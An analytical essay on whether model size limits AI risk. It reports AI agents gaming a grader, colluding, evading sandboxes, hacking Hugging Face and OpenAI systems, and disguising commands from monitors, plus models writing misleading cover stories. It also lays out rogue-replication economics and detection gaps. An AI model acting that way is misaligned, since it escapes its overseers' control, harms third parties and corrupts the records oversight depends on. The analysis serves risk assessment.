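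They used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a single skill such as breaking encryption or finding a flaw in a website. The easiest tasks are suitable for a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest need ten or more years of experience. The other was the cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack from beginning to end without human help.

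On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On the main range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. UK AISI gives less weight to the range result because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

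The open models were cheaper too. One long attempt at the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applied a similar method to general ability, using the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons over several years. For each major open model, Raschka looked back from the day its weights became public to the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high.

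| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

These figures measure each open model's lag on the day of its release, when the lag is smallest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the leading open model.

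### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates mostly fall between 2 and 7 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, shows the gap peaking at almost 10 months around December 2024, then shrinking to 2 to 3.5 months. Epoch AI found an average gap of 4 months for early 2026 on its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

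Some of the variation comes from which ability is measured. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of UK AISI, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but similar in hacking to one from February 2026, which puts it six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. But the pattern is not stable. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that the best open model at hacking, GLM-5.3, was further behind than GLM-5.2 had been on UK AISI's short tasks.

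The measured gap also depends on the age of the test. Once the leading models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer show how far ahead they are, and the others seem to catch up. On a very new and hard test, open models may score zero, which gives little indication of how many months they need to catch up. SemiAnalysis therefore uses different benchmarks for models from different periods. Developers can also train a model to do well on popular tests, which makes the gap look smaller than it is in actual use.

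For the argument about hosts, the most important choice in these estimates is the starting date. Most start when the public can first use a closed model, but as Raschka notes, developers may have had equally good private models earlier. Anthropic's staff were widely using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on general sale in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above it on the Progress Index when its weights came out on 4 November. If the early Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic's lead in general ability lasted at most 253 days (a little over eight months), with less than five months of that coming after Fable 5 went on sale.

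Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, because followers improve quickly partly by learning from whoever is ahead, and such learning gets harder as the gap closes.

### What Kimi K3 could and could not do

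Kimi K3 is an example of a gap of a few months. UK AISI and CAISI tested its hacking ability together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot AI published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the strongest American closed models and with GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking.

The agencies used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model is told about a flaw and must turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage, starting with reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and ending with arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

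They also used "The Last Ones", the main range in UK AISI's earlier study. It has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the model must first explore the network and break into a web application, then steal passwords, move from machine to machine, tamper with the system that builds the company's software, and copy out data. The later steps take more work and more specialised knowledge.

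| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the leaders, and furthest behind at the hardest stage. But in one of its ten attempts at the network, it completed all 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do this, in April, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did so about three months later.

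It succeeded in only one of its ten attempts, whereas the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven of theirs. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 percent to over 40 percent. But a low success rate protects victims only if failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. At a true rate of 10 percent, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have a 65 percent chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

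UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network they used had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. The agencies ran only some of their usual tests because of how they had to host the model. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results from those models.

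Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. A user of the open model therefore had all of its hacking ability, while a customer of a closed model had only the part the developer allowed. For the public, the practical gap was smaller than it appears from the test scores.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran Kimi K3 on its own machines and reached a similar view. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly tested model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. Kimi K3 still solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set, which requires finding new flaws in real software. Irregular thinks the difference lies less in knowledge of security than in the ability to keep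 a long operation going after setbacks, which a model would also need to act for long without human help.

### Removing an ability before release

Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a great deal of extra reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. It also trained a version with that material included, to measure the difference. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called such a frank account unusual for a product launch.

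| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot AI's test of attacks on real software flaws |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cut | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cut doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Most of its new hacking ability evidently came from general improvements in programming and long tasks, which Moonshot AI could not remove without spoiling the product.

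A determined user can probably recover some of the lost ability by training the published model on the missing material. Users can also avoid that work by downloading V4.1-Flash, which scored higher than the trimmed model. Holding back an ability therefore delays its spread only if all developers at the same level do it.

The comparison with Kimi K3 also weakens the case for relying on size to control models. In about three months, the test score more than doubled while the model stayed in the same size class, so hosts that already had the hardware for Kimi K3 could get the extra ability by downloading the newer model.

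### From a large model to a small one

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that let a developer reach the same ability with less computation. They include better model designs, cleaner training data and more efficient training procedures. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is *r*, then after *t* years:

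computation needed = original computation ÷ *r*ᵗ

Suppose training a model takes 10²⁶ operations today. The training run would cost about $140 million on H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed and rented at $2 an hour each. The table shows how the cost of training a model with the same ability would fall if chip prices stayed the same.

| Years later | Falling 3× a year | Falling 10× a year |
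|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140 million | $140 million |
| 1 | $46 million | $14 million |
| 2 | $15 million | $1.4 million |
| 3 | $5 million | $140,000 |
| 4 | $1.7 million | $14,000 |

If the cost falls at the slower rate, only well-funded companies and governments could train such a model three years later, whereas a university department could do so if it falls at the faster rate. If the cost falls 60-fold a year, the top of the range, it would be about $39,000 after two years. Nobody knows which rate is right, and the rate may differ between abilities. The figures also exclude staff, data and failed experiments, which add a lot to the cost for anyone starting from nothing.

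Reducing the computation needed for training does not shrink a model by the same factor. Training computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, so if a developer reduced both equally, a tenfold cut in computation would make the model only about 3.2 times smaller (the square root of 10). A gaming card with 32 GB of memory can hold about 50 billion parameters at 4.25 bits each, so a model of Kimi K3's size would have to shrink 56-fold to fit. That would take about three and a half years if the computation needed fell tenfold each year, and over seven years if it fell threefold.

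In practice, developers can shrink models faster by training small ones on much more data and by distilling larger models into them. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter in open models has grown about threefold a year since 2022.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It has not listed a newer estimate. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones to particular tests, so the delay in real use may be longer. The estimate also predates the recent models that can work alone for hours, an ability that may be harder to fit into a small model.

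Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that a single gaming card would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Osman runs a company that promotes AI on people's own computers, and so has reason to be optimistic. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed model at hacking, so the forecast implies that a gaming computer would match that closed model after about two years, at least twice Epoch AI's figure. The shorter delay is more believable for narrow skills such as competition mathematics, and the longer one for long, independent work.

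Barnett also worries that one consumer card could eventually *train* a catastrophically dangerous model. Control through computing power would then probably be impossible. The table suggests that this is many years away at 3× a year, but AI systems that do AI research could bring it sooner. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because people cannot unlearn a method.

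### Why know-how leaks more easily than weights

A follower gets these savings only if it knows the methods, and leading developers keep many of them secret. In 2024 RAND focused on weights, partly because secret methods are harder to protect, but its researchers addressed those methods in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that know-how is spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass it on.

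A 500-word description of a training method takes up about 3 kilobytes, roughly one five-hundred-millionth of the size of Kimi K3's published files. A limit on outgoing data that made stealing a model's weights take several years would let the description through in less than a second.

The researchers found 44 ways for attackers to get such know-how, and defined five levels of protection to match five classes of attacker, as RAND had done for weights. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which limits each employee's knowledge to what the job requires. The two lowest levels mostly extend ordinary company practice, while the two highest could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government help and years of preparation.

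Unlike guards and locks, compartmentalisation also slows a company's own work, because researchers make progress by hearing about one another's results. A company that stops its researchers from talking to one another could protect its methods for longer and still lose its lead.

Stolen know-how helps companies and governments with many accelerators much more than it helps criminals, because the thief still has to train a model. But it stays useful for longer than stolen weights, because a good method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, while the weights are a single model that gradually goes out of date.

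### What a defender can do with the time

A developer that restricts a model keeps its abilities from others for some months, and off gaming computers for a year or two. Premise 3 is true for that long. UK AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a "preparation time" for defenders, who can use the best closed models before attackers have equally good ones without safeguards.

In security, the obvious way to prepare is to find and repair flaws, as Anthropic's partners were meant to do with Mythos Preview. But a repair helps only after people install it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test by Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, studied repairs that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. It used them to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Software makers can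 use the time before an ability spreads to deliver repairs sooner after publishing them.

Security teams may not have enough people to fix the flaws being found. In October 2026 so many serious flaws became public that some called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) saw the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, but expected the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

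To guard against loss of control, a leading developer can test how a model behaves when it has a difficult goal and little supervision, and which warning signs appear before it resists correction. If the developer shares the results, the many organisations that later host an equally capable open model will know what to watch for, and won't each have to discover the same problems in a live system. This testing can be done in months, but other measures, such as the highest levels of security, take years, so developers and governments have to begin them before the dangerous model exists.

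Each new closed model starts another period of this kind. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network in every run they completed. The network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If open-weight models stay as far behind as they have been recently, one of them will be able to do the same in the first half of 2027.

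## Whether a model could keep itself running outside its host

A model that can break into a well-defended network might also be able to copy itself onto other people's machines. Premise 4 is that such a copy could not keep itself running there. A model's size should support this premise more than it supports the others, because a copy that nobody controls needs the same hardware as any other copy.

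### What a rogue copy needs

METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, described this danger in 2024 as the "rogue replication" threat model. In Barnett's summary, future systems might acquire computing resources, copy their weights to new servers and adapt when people try to shut them down, all without relying on humans. To keep running, a rogue copy would have to obtain its weights, find hardware that can run them, pay for that hardware or keep it some other way, and survive attempts to shut it down.

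Size does little to keep a model from obtaining its weights, unless they are private and the host limits outgoing data.

Finding hardware would be difficult for a model as large as Kimi K3, which needs at least eight of the newest accelerators. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable accelerators. They think that finding one of these servers with weak enough security is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. They were considering models that run on one or two accelerators, so the obstacle should be considerably greater for a model that needs eight.

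Barnett is less reassured by hardware requirements and thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster too small for anyone to be monitoring. Both views can be right. Servers with eight modern accelerators are rare among the world's computers, but thousands of organisations can rent one, and a rogue copy would need only a single server to get started.

Size also affects how well a copy could survive a shutdown. The usual protection against losing a machine is to have a spare, but each spare copy of a very large model needs another eight accelerators. The same money could pay for dozens of spare copies of a small model.

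Grey and Segerie worry that once there are many copies, those that earn more or avoid detection better will outlast the rest, making the surviving population steadily harder to remove. This selection depends on differences between copies, and copies of the same weights differ only in their instructions and in what they have stored since they started. They would need further training to differ more, which takes much more hardware for a large model than for a small one. Selection is therefore a more serious concern for small models.

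METR has since turned to a case where none of these obstacles applies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, in which a model runs without permission on its own developer's machines. Such a model doesn't need to move its weights or rent machines, so its size offers no protection.

### Earning the rent

A rogue copy that rents its hardware can last only if:

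income per hour ≥ cost of hardware per hour

The table applies this to a model the size of Kimi K3 and to one with 30 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each. The assumed rental price for the newest accelerators is $8 an hour each. The price of the single accelerator, an older Nvidia A100, comes from Air and colleagues.

| | Size of Kimi K3 | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Eight of the newest accelerators | One A100 |
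| Size of the weights | 1,561 GB | 60 GB |
| Time to send them at 1 gigabit a second | 3.5 hours | 8 minutes |
| Rent per hour | $64 | $1–2 |
| Rent per year | $561,000 | $8,800–17,500 |

A rogue copy of Kimi K3 would compete with every company that sells access to the same model, so it probably could not charge the $64 an hour that a skilled professional can earn, even though leading models now do a good deal of professional work. At 50 tokens a second, a copy working on one job writes 180,000 tokens an hour. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million tokens of output, so a customer could buy that much output for $2.70. At that price, the copy would have to work on about 24 such jobs at once, around the clock, to pay its rent. Eight accelerators have enough memory for this, but finding the customers would be difficult, and legitimate hosts can spread their costs over larger and more efficient clusters.

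A stolen copy of a closed model would have fewer competitors, so it could charge more. It would also attract more attention, since the developer would want to know who else was selling its model.

A model could make far more money from crime than from legitimate work. One theft of $1 million would cover the large model's hardware rental for about 21 months, so hardware costs would do little to stop a model that is good at stealing money and keeping it. The model would still have to pay a cloud company through an account in somebody's name, and investigators could trace the money.

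The basic condition also leaves out the cost of starting again after a shutdown. If a new copy costs *K* dollars to set up and runs for *L* hours on average before someone stops it, the condition becomes:

income per hour ≥ cost of hardware per hour + *K* ÷ *L*

Suppose that setting up a copy costs two days' rent. If copies last ten days on average, each must earn 1.2 times its rent, or about $77 an hour for the large model. If defenders stop copies after one day, each must earn three times its rent, or $192 an hour. For the small model, which rents for $1.50 an hour, the required income rises from $1.80 to $4.50 an hour. Faster shutdowns can therefore leave a large model unable to cover its costs, while a small one might still manage.

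A copy could also avoid rent by running on hardware it had broken into. The owner would lose the use of equipment worth $64 an hour, or more than $1,500 a day. Organisations that own such machines usually have work waiting for them, so somebody would probably soon ask why a server was busy. A single graphics card often sits idle, so its owner might not notice for months.

### How conspicuous each would be

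A server with eight of the newest accelerators draws roughly 14 kilowatts at full load, as much as about ten American homes use on average. It needs industrial cooling and a high-capacity power supply, which in practice means a data centre with staff and metered electricity. A single card draws no more than a few hundred watts and works in an ordinary room.

The large model is also easier to notice on a network, because its files are 26 times the size of the small model's. Cloud companies know how many of their newest servers each customer rents, and a shortage of these servers gives the companies a reason to check who is using them. They would learn much less from seeing another customer rent one older accelerator.

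A running copy of a model is more suspicious if the model's weights are not public. If a server outside Anthropic and its partners were running Claude Mythos Preview, that alone would show that something had gone wrong. A server running Kimi K3, an open-weight model, could belong to any of the organisations that host it legally. An investigator would have to find out who controlled the server, which might be a company that exists only on paper. Size makes the machine visible in both cases, but it does not distinguish a machine running Kimi K3 from those of the model's legal hosts.

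### What tests have measured

The most systematic measurements come from a set of tests called RepliBench. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on the same 11 tasks, which included passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company.

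The models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They did worst at installing a copy on the new hardware and keeping lasting access to it. Premise 4 depends on these later steps. Grey and Segerie reviewed earlier results from the benchmark and found that models still had trouble passing identity checks, setting up copies that keep running, and getting past realistic security.

A model's chance of replicating can be much lower than its 60 percent score on separate tasks, because it would have to complete every step in sequence. If replication took four steps, each with an independent 60 percent chance of success, an attempt would succeed only 13 percent of the time. Ten such attempts would have a 75 percent chance of at least one success, provided the failures did not alert anyone. The tests were simplified versions of the real tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute judged that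 models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the whole sequence without being noticed.

In May 2026 Air and colleagues reported that AI models had broken into deliberately weak test machines and installed working copies of an open-weight model there without human help. The best model succeeded in 81 percent of the attempts it did not refuse. The researchers added that running the most capable models "may require specialized infrastructure and substantially more hardware".

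Both sets of results are older than today's leading models, which are much better at hacking and at long tasks, so current scores are probably higher. Better skills would help a model find hardware and earn money, but they would not reduce the number of accelerators it needs.

A model that can replicate itself will not necessarily try to. The UK AI Security Institute saw no model try spontaneously, but researchers have provoked attempts in two experiments cited by Air and colleagues. In one, by Zhang and others, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. In the other, by Greenblatt and others, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. Both experiments created special circumstances,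 so they are a poor guide to ordinary use.

The lack of spontaneous attempts is less reassuring after events in 2026. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reported that researchers were especially alarmed that summer by runaway agents that got onto the internet and, at least once, coordinated there. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. But an agent that reaches the internet is still far from being able to run there without its host. As long as it runs on the host's accelerators, the host can stop it by switching them off.

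Developers gave autonomous replication less weight in their policies while the test scores were rising. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a reason to require stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. The companies may have good reasons to think other abilities matter more.

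### Smaller models and willing hosts

A large model might not need to run at full size outside its host. Air and colleagues suggest that a capable system could reduce the hardware it needs by distilling itself into a smaller model, substituting another model, or using more efficient software. It could then have small models carry out its plans on ordinary machines, without needing eight accelerators at each location.

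Small models distilled from a large one would lack much of its ability. Distillation preserves narrow skills better than broad ones, and carrying out a plan over several months despite surprises takes broad ability. If the large model kept directing the small ones, its host could cut them off by stopping it. If they worked alone, they would be more numerous than the large model but less capable. The objection is therefore strongest for simple, repetitive harm such as fraud, and weakest for the complicated schemes that people fear most from the largest models.

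People might also host a large model willingly, whether for money or out of conviction or attachment. Their support counts as income in the condition for lasting, so a copy with a rich enough backer would not need to earn anything. Most individuals could not pay $561,000 a year, but a wealthy one easily could, and a small group could share the cost. Many more people could afford $10,000 or $15,000 a year for a small model.

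A copy run by a willing host is not strictly a rogue copy while the host remains in charge, because the host can still switch the machine off. It becomes one if the host can no longer stop it or no longer dares to. This might make little difference to the public, since a host who refuses to stop a dangerous model is as much of a problem as a machine with no host.

Both routes leave traces. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual accelerator use, new copies of the software that runs models, and network scanning. People leave more traces, including bank payments, rental contracts and electricity bills, and their colleagues may talk. A court can also order a person to turn a machine off.

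These traces help only if somebody looks for them in time. Ordinary AI companies also move large files and keep their accelerators busy, so most such signals are innocent. Air and colleagues found that each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up in their tests, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A very large model would spread more slowly, because its files are about 13 times as large as those of the biggest model they copied, and it would soon run out of suitable machines. Ten doublings would produce 1,024 copies, which would need over 8,000 of the newest accelerators. Their owners would notice them missing, but it might take much longer for anyone to see a pattern in the loss of 1,024 older accelerators scattered among as many businesses.

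### Stopping an AI that has already spread

AI companies are building kill switches for their own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that researchers do not yet know whether these would stop a system designed to evade them. A company's kill switch also works only on machines the company controls.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered what a government could do if premise 4 had failed completely and a rogue AI running all over the world posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer examined three responses that one country could in principle carry out quickly by itself: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. None was reliable, and all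 carried great uncertainty and a risk of catastrophic side effects, as Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reported.

A nuclear explosion high above the ground releases a burst of energy that can damage power grids and electronics over a huge area. *How to kill a rogue AI*, an article from the news site Vox, describes a 1962 test over the Pacific that put out streetlights in Hawaii, well over a thousand kilometres away. Stopping an AI everywhere would take many explosions, which would also cut off power to hospitals and water pumps. Another nuclear state might mistake the launches for an attack and retaliate. The bursts might also fail to disable the AI, since Barnett notes that some data centres are shielded against them.

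An internet shutdown would avoid the nuclear danger but would be very hard to carry out. The internet has no central switch, and data can take many routes through cables owned by many companies and countries. A complete shutdown would stop payments, deliveries and much of the emergency response, at enormous economic cost. Each copy would also keep running on its own server, unable to communicate until the connection returned.

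Specialised AI tools would do less direct damage, but a program able to hunt another AI across the world's computers would need many of the abilities that made its target dangerous. Its makers would have to be confident they could stop it afterwards, and they would probably be building or releasing it in a hurry.

These costs are a good reason to stop a rogue AI before it spreads, and defenders have a better chance of doing so if the model is very large. With only a few suitable machines to search, they could hope to shut down the servers involved and leave everything else running. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) think that cutting the electricity would be most useful when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that the authorities can identify.

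Even then, they found, US officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough. In two recent events, backup supplies kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If the company that owns the machines refused to switch them off, officials would realistically have to go to court to force it.

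## Whether the hosts control the models they run

Cutting the power to a data centre is a last resort for when the owner can't or won't stop the model. Premise 5 is that the owner can stop it. Having few hosts limits how many organisations could lose control of a model, but any of them still could, and the model could do harm without leaving its host's machines.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. According to thezvi, six match those in the company's April assessment of Mythos Preview, and the other two are undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments. Only one of the eight requires the model's weights to leave the company. In the other seven, the model would cause harm through work people have given it or on machines it can already reach.

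### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that use software tools to do a task), and each had to break into a flawed program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have cut them off from the internet and from one another.

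According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared service for installing software. In five days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model it never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical account, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code.

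The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They soon worked out the flags by other means, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. So they looked for ways to fool the program, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how agents got the flags, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

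METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". A few refused, but over 90 percent of the 533 agents that were using the message board before the attack quickly took part.

From 13 to 19 July, agents also got into OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a group of research computers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on those computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. The agents did not need to move any weights to do this. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customers' data or its products.

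These events are weak evidence about a model that plots against its host, because the agents were trying to get a passing score and showed little sign of pursuing anything else. They are much better evidence that a leading host can fail to direct its models during routine work.

The figures are approximate. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to review, so they left much of the reading to AI models that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details, although the investigators say that they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI's account agrees with theirs on the main points.

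### Warnings that did not stop the agents

OpenAI could have switched off the agents at any time because they were running on its accelerators, and it had several chances to notice that it should.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access |
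| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared software service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and rebuild the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
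| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems and begins stopping the runs |

The final alert came on 19 July, 22 days after the 27 June alert and nearly eight weeks after staff first saw the message board. The leaders of the security response in early July did not know what the board was or why it mattered. Hugging Face, the victim, ended the attack by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before the host noticed it.

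OpenAI already had software that reads a model's reasoning and flags misconduct, but had not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had also left out its usual safeguards because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. In later tests, adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

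Premise 5 is therefore more believable for products than for research. But a developer's most capable models are in research first, often for months, and the developer has to remove some of the protection to test them for dangerous abilities.

Supervision also depends on accurate records. METR found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had disguised some of its actions, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. All the disguises it found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning about them was about the scoring program, not people. METR could not rule out that it had missed better disguises. A host that runs thousands of agents can read only a tiny part of what they do, so it must be able to trust the records its monitoring software checks.

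The incident fits the European definition of loss of control because OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents, although it did stop them once it understood what they were doing. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

### Incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

Fortune (2026) reported that, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Three models were involved, including an unreleased one, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

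The cause was partly human error. Anthropic had unintentionally left the internet open in 141,006 runs of an evaluation, and in three of them a model hacked a real organisation. At that rate, about one run in 47,000, a host that made the same mistake in a million runs should expect about 21 attacks.

Anthropic discovered the three attacks only when it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI. thezvi considers this a serious problem for the company's risk report, which relies on the claim that monitoring would catch a model trying to do something catastrophic. The objection is strong, although a catastrophic plan would probably take many more steps than a single break-in and so offer more chances to notice it. The risk report also discloses that in one case agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

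More cases came out in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) lists an OpenAI agent that in June got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics. The authorities heard about it three months later. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Other agents used developers' keys they had found online to get data from the US Census Bureau.

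The known damage from these incidents is modest so far. The incidents do not show that the hosts are careless by the standards of ordinary companies, and some disclosures were unusually frank. But they happened at two of the organisations with the most money, skill and reason to prevent them, and premise 5 has to hold for every host, including those with less of all three.

### Models that stay inside the company

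A model that is never released has only one host, its developer. Anthropic's Model 2 is an example. Axios reported in August 2026 that staff use it "heavily" for programming, agentic work and generating data (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). In a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

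These uses are closely related to several of Anthropic's eight pathways, including planting weaknesses in code and corrupting training data. There is no sign that Model 2 has deliberately done either, but heavy internal use gives it more opportunities to do so.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent security incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic's step-by-step argument still led to "very low", but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Anthropic was also less confident than before that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in the models.

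Three months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on the internal debates at the two companies. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them.

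The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Mills gives no figures for how often a model misled its monitors or resisted control. Still, the account fits incidents the companies have documented themselves. The hidden reasoning would be especially serious because OpenAI's main remedy after July was to monitor reasoning more widely.

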